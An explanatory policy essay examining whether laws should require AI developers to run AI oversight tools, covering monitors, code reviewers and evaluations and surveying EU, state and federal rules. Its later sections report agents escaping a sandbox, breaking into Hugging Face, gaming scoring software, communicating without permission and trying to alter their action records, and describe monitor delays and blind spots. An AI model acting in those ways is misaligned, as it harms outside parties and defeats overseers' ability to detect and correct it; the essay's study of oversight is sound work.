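# Requiring AI Developers to Use AI-Assisted Oversight Tools

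## What AI-assisted oversight tools do and what it means to require one

An AI-assisted oversight tool is software that uses artificial intelligence to review, monitor or evaluate another AI system, with or without a person acting on what it finds. The companies that develop the most capable AI systems already use such tools on their own work, mainly because AI agents now do much of that work and produce more than the staff can read. Agents are programs that carry out a task over many steps by writing code, running commands and operating other software. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that AI wrote roughly 90% of the company's code.

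The companies mostly adopted these tools voluntarily. Whether the law can and should require them is a separate question, and an ambiguous one, because people who favour "requiring oversight tools" may have quite different software and kinds of law in mind.

### Review, monitoring and evaluation

Review means that an AI reads a piece of work and flags problems in it. It is commonly used on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a company's code that a colleague traditionally reads before they go in. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system that the company runs on nearly every pull request. Several agents search the change for bugs in parallel, check their findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. A person still decides whether to approve the change. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. After Anthropic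 introduced the system, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that would have broken the login checks of a live service, and the engineer responsible said they would not have caught the problem themselves.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also automatically reviews every pull request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that programmers there change their code after 52.7% of the tool's comments. The team deliberately let the reviewer miss some real bugs to reduce false alarms, reasoning that engineers bypass a noisy tool. That tradeoff is sensible for a product people are free to ignore, but a legislature might choose differently. A law that simply copied company practice would adopt the same tradeoff. The reviewer and the agent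 that writes the code are also the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often comments lead to a change, which is 46% of the time on code written entirely by the agent and 53% on code written by people. They take the similar figures as a sign that oversight has held up, though the comparison cannot count bugs the reviewer missed.

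The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* explains that monitoring an agent means watching what it does while it works, rather than reviewing the finished product at the end. A monitor is a tool that checks an AI system's activity during use and raises alerts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how they fit together. Small classifiers first scan the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. A second AI model then checks the agent's recent reasoning and actions for deception or unauthorised steps. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run its own code to examine the evidence. Traffic from the company's internal coding agents skips the first scan, because that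 scan is too sensitive for it, and goes straight to the second model at the end of each turn of work.

The speed of monitoring matters. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September 2026 case in which a model in training reached the live internet through a network fault. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. A few months earlier, monitoring of coding agents was slower. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), which summarises an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI, reports that OpenAI's monitoring covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic but that the review came about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, too, the check came after the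 session had ended. A warning could therefore reach someone after the agent's code had gone into the company's systems.

Evaluation means testing a model, usually before release. In an automated evaluation, the developer gives the model a fixed set of tasks, and a program, often another AI model, scores the answers against set criteria. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes such tests as a way to measure known risks, and pairs them with monitoring and with adversarial audits that look for unknown ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some of its own staff a model trained for very long tasks and then saw failures that its existing pre-release tests had not captured. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring of the agent's whole course of action before restoring access. A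 law that required only evaluation would have done little about those failures, because nobody had yet written the tests that would have found them.

### Software that is easily mistaken for an oversight tool

A lot of software helps a company obey the law without overseeing any AI system. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier use the term "compliance-automating AI" for AI that does the work a regulation requires. Their examples include automated tests of a model's dangerous abilities, which are a form of oversight, but also filing transparency reports, tracking changes in the law, training employees and writing to regulators, which are not. A developer could therefore automate all its required paperwork without having any person or AI monitor what its agents do.

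The line is less clear for software that judges legal compliance directly. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, sketch two programs, the Inspector and the Mechanic. The Inspector uses information about an AI system to diagnose whether it complies with a given law. The Mechanic then edits the data, code or documents and returns them for inspection until they pass. The Inspector deals with legal questions, such as whether a set of training data meets an article of the European Union's AI Act, while an oversight tool deals with matters of fact, such as whether an agent tried to get out of its test environment. The two can share parts, because an Inspector may need to run tests on the model itself, and those tests are automated evaluation even when they are part of compliance software.

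Regulators can also use AI, but a law that equips them to do so places no duty on developers. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine agencies using software to sort public comments on a draft rule or to answer a company's request for guidance almost immediately, neither of which involves examining an AI system's behaviour.

An outside investigator may, however, run much the same software as a developer. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used AI to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them enormous, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up. This cost roughly $400,000, and METR repeatedly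 had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limits. The work was close to what a monitor does, but it began after the break-in, whereas a duty on developers aims to catch such activity earlier. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its own expanded monitor, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today.

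### Whom a duty would cover, and what it would order

Laws on advanced AI tend to single out frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more computation than a threshold set in law, often 10^26 operations (individual calculations). California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on AI transparency, uses that threshold. According to O'Keefe and Frazier, it corresponded to about $100 million in training costs when policymakers proposed it in 2023, so it roughly identified wealthy companies as well as powerful models. The price of computation keeps falling, so companies can reach the threshold by spending less.

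Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including before release. It needs its own term because laws written for products often apply only once a product reaches customers, so they don't cover the period when staff already rely on the model before release. Kwon and Casper point out that staff frequently use versions with fewer safeguards than the public one. Such a model may have permission to change the company's code or start training other models. Customers and outside researchers never see this use, and regulators cannot easily tell which internal systems exist.

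The basic choice for a legislature is between an outcome rule and a tool requirement. An outcome rule requires developers to reach a result but lets them choose the method. Lawyers also call this performance-based regulation, and its supporters usually argue that firms will find cheaper methods than a legislature would. A tool requirement obliges developers to use a kind of tool, or a particular approved tool. Suppose one statute requires a developer to notice within an hour whenever one of its agents enters a computer system without permission, and another requires it to run an AI monitor. A developer with no monitor would break the second statute even if its agents never entered a system without permission, and one with an excellent monitor could still break the first if the monitor missed an intrusion.

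### Five strengths of legal demand

Regulators have several options between leaving developers alone and telling them which product to install. The table applies five of them, from weakest to strongest, to the monitoring of a company's internal coding agents. The rules in the table are hypothetical.

| Legal demand | A rule on internal coding agents | A developer that runs no monitor |
|---|---|---|
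| Encouragement | Developers that monitor their agents face fewer inspections | Acts lawfully and forgoes the benefit |
| Disclosure | Every developer must publish whether it monitors its agents, and how | Acts lawfully if it admits the fact |
| A duty that only a tool can meet in practice | Every developer must detect and stop unauthorised access by an agent within an hour | Breaks the law at the first case it misses |
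| A required kind of tool | Every developer must run an AI monitor on all agent sessions and send its alerts to a person | Breaks the law from the first day |
| A required product | Every developer must run a monitor from the regulator's approved list | Breaks the law, as does a developer with an unlisted monitor of its own |

Incentives can make a voluntary tool almost as widely used as a required one. O'Keefe and Frazier consider several rewards for firms that properly use approved compliance software, including protection from negligence suits and a presumption that the firm obeyed the law, which the regulator would have to rebut. Rules like these, which give legal protection to a firm that has taken a specified step, are called safe harbours. If firms fear lawsuits enough, nearly all of them will use the software to get the protection.

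The usefulness of a disclosure requirement depends almost entirely on how much the developer has to reveal. In June 2026, Anthropic could have answered "yes" if asked only whether it monitored its coding agents, without revealing that the monitoring ran after the fact or that, according to Help Net Security, people reviewed roughly thirty summaries a week. A useful rule would require developers to report what share of sessions the monitor covers, how long an alert takes and who reads it. SB 53 already requires developers to assess and report catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not require them to name the oversight tool.

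An outcome rule can make an AI oversight tool necessary without mentioning AI, by requiring a result that a company can't achieve without one. Suppose a rule gives companies an hour to detect problems. A company with twenty agents might hire people to watch them, but a company whose agents work around the clock, in numbers no staff could follow, would need a tool. Even then, it would need the tool only because of how it has chosen to work. It could instead run fewer agents, or cut them off from the internet and from sensitive systems so that there is less to detect. An outcome rule allows these alternatives, and some of them may be safer than a monitor.

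Drafters of a law that requires a kind of oversight tool need to decide when the tool must act. If the statute requires an "AI monitor" but doesn't specify timing, a review that happens after the code has gone live will satisfy it. The after-the-fact arrangements of mid-2026 would not satisfy a requirement that the monitor step in before harm occurs. This stricter requirement is technically possible to meet in at least some settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, built for the company's test environments, that blocks an agent's attempt to escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

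Oversight tools also depend on the people who review their warnings. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Someone also has to write down what the agents are allowed to do. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express. A company could comply by installing the required monitor without ever defining that boundary.

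If developers had to use a particular product, the regulator would not have to evaluate each company's own system. O'Keefe and Frazier raise this possibility when discussing state-approved compliance tools but don't settle it. They think whether a firm may insist on its own method should depend on how much harder that would make the regulator's checking. Such a requirement would be difficult to apply to coding agents. OpenAI tailors its monitor so closely to its own traffic that one layer does not run on internal coding work at all. Help Net Security also notes that when a company introduces a new model, the monitor applies rules based on the old model's behavior until someone updates them. An approved product would need updating just as often, and if each update needed fresh approval, the developer would have to either delay its new model or run it under a monitor meant for the old one.

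## What the law now asks of AI developers

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to run an AI monitor, an AI code reviewer or any other named oversight tool. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable models to write down how they will manage the worst risks and to report serious incidents, and the EU also requires them to test their models. But a few of these duties are hard to meet without an oversight tool, and one Californian law on a different subject requires companies to supply a particular kind of tool. The table places these laws, and two federal bills, on the five-step scale that runs from encouragement to a required product.

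| Law or bill | Standing in December 2026 | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | For testing, a duty that only a tool can meet in practice |
| Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice | Voluntary; a way of complying with the Act | Disclosure, plus testing and monitoring duties that are hard to meet without tools |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Disclosure, plus a duty to keep to what the developer published |
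| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed; audits begin in 2028 | The same, with a yearly outside audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in a House committee | Disclosure; for the largest developers, possibly a duty that only a tool can meet |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | A duty that only a tool can meet, for shutdown and not for monitoring |
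| California's SB 942 | Start date of August 2, 2026 | A required kind of tool, though not an oversight tool |

### The EU's binding Act and voluntary Code

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to assess and mitigate the risks they find. The Act mentions tools only for testing and doesn't require them to use AI, but automated evaluation is now such a large part of testing a frontier model that a developer could hardly comply without it. For mitigation, the Act requires a result but leaves the method open.

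A Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote its chapter on the most capable models. The *Safety & Security Chapter* calls the Code "a voluntary tool" for complying with the Act. A developer that signs can point to the Code as evidence that it meets Article 55. A developer that declines to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, must still meet Article 55 and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Code therefore can't impose a tool on a company that hasn't signed it. It may still affect such a company, because officials judging whether an unusual method is adequate will probably compare it with what the signatories do.

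The chapter mentions oversight tools mostly as examples of how signatories can meet its requirements. Measure 1.2 requires "lighter-touch model evaluations" at chosen points in a model's development, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation or access widens, and gives automated evaluations as an example. The full assessment required before release needs qualified specialists, outside evaluators in most cases, and enough time, for which the chapter suggests at least 20 business days. Automated testing therefore serves as a quick check between thorough assessments run by people. Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" for the full assessment, with examples ranging from sets of questions and answers to studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a harmful task. Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations and lists eight examples,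 including "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs", cleaning the training data, and limiting who may use the model.

An example in a legal text is less binding than a rule, but a signatory can't simply ignore it. Under the chapter's opening principles, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. A signatory must also describe all its mitigations to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, explain how they satisfy Measure 5.1 and where they fall short, and keep a record of why it chose the methods it relies on. A developer that runs no monitor therefore doesn't break a rule by that fact alone, but it has to persuade the regulator that another mitigation is adequate.

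Measure 3.5 comes closest to requiring a monitor. Signatories must conduct "appropriate post-market monitoring" and consider eleven listed methods, though they need not use any particular one. Some methods, such as collecting user feedback, involve no AI. Another is to monitor what outsiders can't see, such as the chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts) that some developers hide from customers.

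A separate clause in the same measure is firmer. If a signatory provides or deploys an AI system built on its own model, its monitoring must include "monitoring the model as part of these AI systems". This seems to cover a company's in-house coding agents. A signatory that let its released models write its code without monitoring them would have trouble showing that it complied, and in practice this monitoring requires software. However, the clause sets no time limit, so an after-the-fact review could satisfy it.

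The clause also doesn't apply until a model goes on the market, because that is when post-market monitoring begins under the chapter's glossary. This leaves out the weeks or months in which only staff use the model. OpenAI's model for very long tasks was at that stage when it showed the failures that earlier tests had missed. Only the general duties to assess and mitigate risk "along the entire model lifecycle" apply then, and under those the developer again has only examples and its own judgement to go by.

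The drafters were exact when they wanted to be. Signatories must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. They must also tell the AI Office how each model has been used, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This last duty requires companies to disclose which models they use to oversee other models, but nothing requires them to use models this way.

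The drafters had a practical reason not to specify the tools. Their covering statement names OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the European market, and newer models have since surpassed all three. The statement also proposes reviewing the chapter about every two years. A monitor specified in the text in July 2025 would have fallen behind the models it was meant to monitor well before the first review.

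### California, New York and Illinois

American states rely more on the developer's own written plan. California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company handles catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) summarises the rest of the statute as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

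The statute requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. A developer whose framework says that a monitor covers all its coding agents has therefore created a tool requirement for itself, and it breaks the law if it quietly switches the monitor off. Promising only "appropriate oversight" commits a developer to very little, which gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework general. A company that regrets a specific promise can also amend its framework, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

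SB 53 is more explicit than the EU's Code about internal use. A developer's framework must cover the risks of using its own models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The wording implies that oversight mechanisms exist, but it doesn't require any of them to be an AI or to operate while the agent is working. A company could meet the requirement to cover circumvention by accurately describing its use of locked-down computers and human sign-off.

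Amendments in 2026 brought the text of New York's RAISE Act close to that of California's law, and it likewise covers internal use through the developer's framework and risk assessments. The main institution it adds is an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office could eventually press companies for more detail about their monitors, though the act doesn't name any monitor.

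Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit of compliance with its safeguards for frontier AI, beginning in 2028. An auditor can find out whether a monitor described on paper is actually running, which neither a published framework nor a quarterly summary can establish. The audit covers internal use only to the extent that the safeguards do. If a company never committed to having a monitor, an auditor checking compliance also has little basis for objecting that it should have had one.

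According to Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed. Both companies were already running monitors by mid-2026, so a requirement to have one would have cost them little at first, but a statute that fixed the monitor's design would have cost them more with each new model.

### The FRONTIER Act

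The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It began as part of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says that draft already contained the same main elements of transparency, incident reporting and independent verification.

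The bill copies California's formula almost word for word. A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides "whether to internally utilize such model" and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. About every three months, it would send the Commerce Department a summary of its assessment of the risks from internal use. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring of such developer". As in SB 53, the definitions presuppose monitoring, but the listed duties don't require it.

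Reporting deadlines that start when a developer learns of an incident can discourage monitoring. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. California's deadline also runs from discovery, and the EU Code's runs from when a signatory becomes aware of the incident. A company with a good monitor therefore has more incidents to report, while the deadline may never start for a company that fails to detect an intrusion by its own agent.

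The bill contains a partial remedy for the largest developers. They would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed outside body, to carry out "ongoing assessment" of their framework, governance, "risk-monitoring" and mitigation, for internal use as well as released models. The bill doesn't define risk-monitoring, so an IVO could accept a committee that meets monthly, or it could decide that a company with thousands of agents has a material weakness unless software watches them. Under the second interpretation, a developer could meet the general duty only by using a tool, because of the assessor's professional judgement and not because the statute names one.

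The bill also does not prescribe the assessor's own methods. An applicant for a licence proposes the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it will use, and the Commerce Department decides whether they are adequate. The department can revoke the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, praises the bill because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". That description is fair, and the approach is a reasonable answer to the problem of outdated tools, though Fathom is praising a bill that adopts its own main idea.

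The bill's text sets no penalty for a developer that decides to leave in place a weakness an IVO has found, although it lets the Commerce Department write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the IVO's recommended corrections, and the IVO then gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate. The penalties are for failures such as not hiring an IVO, refusing it access or not responding. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

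Two other provisions could indirectly lead to a tool requirement. The Commerce Department would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Nothing in that part of the bill prevents an official from deciding that a developer can't credibly "identify" incidents among its agents without automated monitoring.

Under the second provision, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The restriction may depend on whether "specified safeguards or security measures" are in place, so an order could forbid a company to run a model internally without a monitor. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes this power as the only way any federal body could restrict a frontier model on such grounds. It would apply to one developer at a time and only in such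 emergencies.

### Where federal legislation stands

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its early sponsors include three Republicans and three Democrats (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August one of them, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models in response to the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a November hearing and a combined bill that could reach the House floor in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

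After Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan outlined a revised version on November 19. It would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, a power the IVO lacks under the July text. An official who found a company's monitoring inadequate could then, in effect, require a monitor. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the revision would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. Obernolte had not signed on by December 1. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it isn't yet possible to tell how specific an order could be.

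Senators have worked on a different approach. In September, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described talks about a "duty of care", under which the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. If most large developers run monitors, an official could treat a company without one as careless, which would make monitors close to compulsory even if the statute never mentioned them. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

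Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. It would require risk testing, published safety plans, incident reports and regular review by registered outside evaluators. Although Anthropic runs its own monitors, its draft again relies on plans and outside checks.

The White House prefers voluntary measures. Its legislative framework of March 2026 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A June executive order asked developers for early access to their models so the government could examine them, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In September President Trump said existing legal powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign a bill with new AI rules. The same month he and the heads of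 the leading AI companies signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary steps, including safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. The accord counts as fairly mild encouragement on the five-step scale.

As of December 4, the Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law would contain. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a binding law will need either the president's signature or many Republican votes. Some Republicans may be willing to support one. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, has said he hopes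 the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

### Laws that do name a tool

So far, frontier laws have generally required plans, reports and results, and left the choice of tools to the developer. The EU's Code contains an exception in its appendix on cybersecurity. Signatories are to equip every network and device with tools for "Endpoint Detection and Response", intrusion detection, or both, to detect malicious activity. These are standard security products that look for signs of an attack on a company's computers. The next item requires a security team to monitor the alerts and respond to them. Another item allows automated security review of certain code instead of, or in addition to, review by a security team.

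Even the intrusion detection provision is not a strict tool requirement, because a signatory may use something else that achieves the same objective and explain the substitution to the AI Office. It is still a useful model because it specifies a kind of tool and its purpose, and lets a developer prove that another method serves that purpose. The drafters could be this specific because companies have bought intrusion detection products for decades and broadly agree on what they are for. The chapter has no equivalent provision for software that monitors AI agents, even though it lists AI models among possible "insider threats".

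The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to shut down their AI systems, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A written plan alone would not meet this requirement. But the bill doesn't specify a mechanism, and the ability to shut down a system is of little use until someone notices that it needs to be shut down.

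The bill also covers less than its origins suggest. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. That breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, but the bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing.

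No frontier safety law plainly requires a tool, but California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, which covers the labelling of AI-generated media, does. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than one million monthly visitors or users and are publicly accessible in the state. Each company must offer the public a free AI detection tool for checking whether an image, video or audio clip was created or altered by that company's system. The legislature passed the act in 2024 with a start date of January 1, 2026, and a later amendment, AB 853, moved the date to August 2, 2026. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

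This is the fourth step on the scale, a required kind of tool. The statute requires that users be able to upload a file or give a link, that other software be able to call the tool automatically, and that the results not reveal personal information about whoever made the content. The company chooses how to build the tool. Such a detector isn't an oversight tool in the sense that monitors and reviewers are, because it examines a finished picture or recording, not how an AI system behaves. It also need not use AI.

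SB 942 shows that a legislature can order an AI company to build software, but the software a monitoring law would require is harder to build. SB 942 requires the company to put a hidden mark in the content its system produces and to provide a tool that can detect that mark, so the company knows in advance exactly what the tool has to find. A monitor has to recognise misconduct that may take a form nobody has seen before, from an agent that may be trying to hide it. Even for the simpler task, the statute sets no minimum accuracy. Companies must collect feedback on how well the tool works and use it in any attempt to improve the tool, so a company whose detector often fails could still be complying with the law.

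## The argument for a requirement, premise by premise

No frontier law yet orders a developer to run an AI monitor. The argument that one should rests on four premises:

1. AI systems do more than people can review.
2. Oversight tools catch harmful behaviour that people would otherwise miss.
3. Developers will use these tools too little unless the law requires them, because outsiders bear much of the harm and competitors gain by skimping.
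4. Requiring the tool works better than requiring a result, making developers pay for the harm they cause, or sending human inspectors.

The argument depends on all four premises. The evidence that people can't keep up is strong. The evidence that tools help is fairly good, though most of it comes from the developers themselves. The claim that developers will do too little is plausible, but it rests more on their incentives than on proven cases of neglect. The weakest premise is that a tool requirement is better than other kinds of law, and whether it holds depends largely on how a legislature drafts the requirement.

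### More activity than people can read

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That share had passed 90% by September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The filing also puts the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 average.

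These figures measure how much code is written, while the premise concerns how much people can read. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a "contribution" or explain how much of the code goes live without a person changing it. Still, the growth in volume illustrates the problem. If an engineer spent half an hour a day in 2024 reading colleagues' changes, reading 45 times as much at the same pace would take 22.5 hours a day. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate productivity, but volume is the right measure here because reviewers have to read the padding too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has already become the constraint on the company's coding.

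Besides code, a full record of an agent's work includes the commands it ran and the reasoning it wrote along the way. Suppose a developer's agents run a million sessions a day and a person needs ten minutes to read each one. Both numbers are invented, and a session that lasts for hours would take much longer to read. Reading every session would take about 166,700 hours a day, which would require about 20,800 people reading eight hours a day, seven days a week. By comparison, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in total at the end of September.

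A company could instead have people read a random 1% of those sessions, which would take only about 208 readers, and a large developer could afford that. How much they would catch depends on how common the bad behaviour is. If it occurs in one session, there is a 1% chance that the sample includes it. If it occurs in 100 sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and with 700 sessions it is 99.9%. Sampling is therefore a decent way to find behaviour that an agent repeats often, but it is very likely to miss something that happens only once, even if it is as serious as deleting a database. The readers also have to recognise the problem, and do so before the damage is done.

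Government examiners face the same problem. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have federal examiners continuously check every frontier developer. ARI expects the government could keep the necessary expertise but "probably cannot sustain the throughput" as the number of developers and models grows.

The main figure outsiders lack is the share of AI work that no person reviews. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill from August 2026, would let federal evaluators ask developers to estimate that share. But developers could decline to take part, according to MeriTalk. Until someone collects the figure, the premise is well supported as a claim about how much people could read, but less so as a claim about how much they now leave unread.

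### Whether tools catch what people miss

Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, before they went live. Skilled engineers had written that code and existing checks had missed the bugs, so the tool finds things that people miss. But it would also have missed about two thirds of those bugs, and bugs are honest mistakes, which are probably easier to find than misconduct an agent is trying to conceal.

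The best-documented evidence of misconduct comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including one it never meant to release, and the agents communicated with one another without permission. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents spent most of their effort tricking the test's scoring software, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. They also tried to alter the records of their actions, which is a reason to doubt any oversight that only reads those records afterwards.

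The victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack before the developer, OpenAI, did. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An OpenAI security alert on July 19 prompted an investigation, which traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents a day later.

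OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chains of thought. They covered most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they did not run on these evaluations. The episode is therefore better evidence of the harm of not having a monitor than of how well monitors work. The main evidence of how well they work is the later replay, in which OpenAI's expanded monitor raised an alert well before the breach.

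That result deserves less weight because the monitor that OpenAI was running in June might have done worse. During the investigation, the company used hindsight to make its monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same case it had learned from.

In late May, people on one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent communicating through an unapproved channel, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a related security incident in early July never learned how significant this was. A monitor would probably have produced more such warnings, but somebody would still have had to act on them. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A law that required a monitor but no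 such response might not have changed what happened in July.

Monitors that are running can also miss misconduct. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared information about how they monitored AI internally. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, though not one that would be very hard to shut down. The companies' monitoring in early 2026 was therefore not enough to rule out a small rogue deployment. The premise still holds in a modest form. A monitor catches some serious misconduct that people would miss or find too late, and how much it catches depends on its error rates.

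### Whether developers would do enough anyway

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests. It had to contain an intrusion, and it reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality. When a developer decides how much to spend on monitoring, it weighs its own possible losses, but it has much less reason to weigh those of a company it has never dealt with.

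Competition makes this worse. Time and computing power spent on monitoring can't go into a better model, and customers can see a better model much more easily than a better monitor. IFP, a US think tank, warns that competitive pressure could push companies to invest in capabilities at the expense of monitoring and control. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), likewise writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". He adds that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

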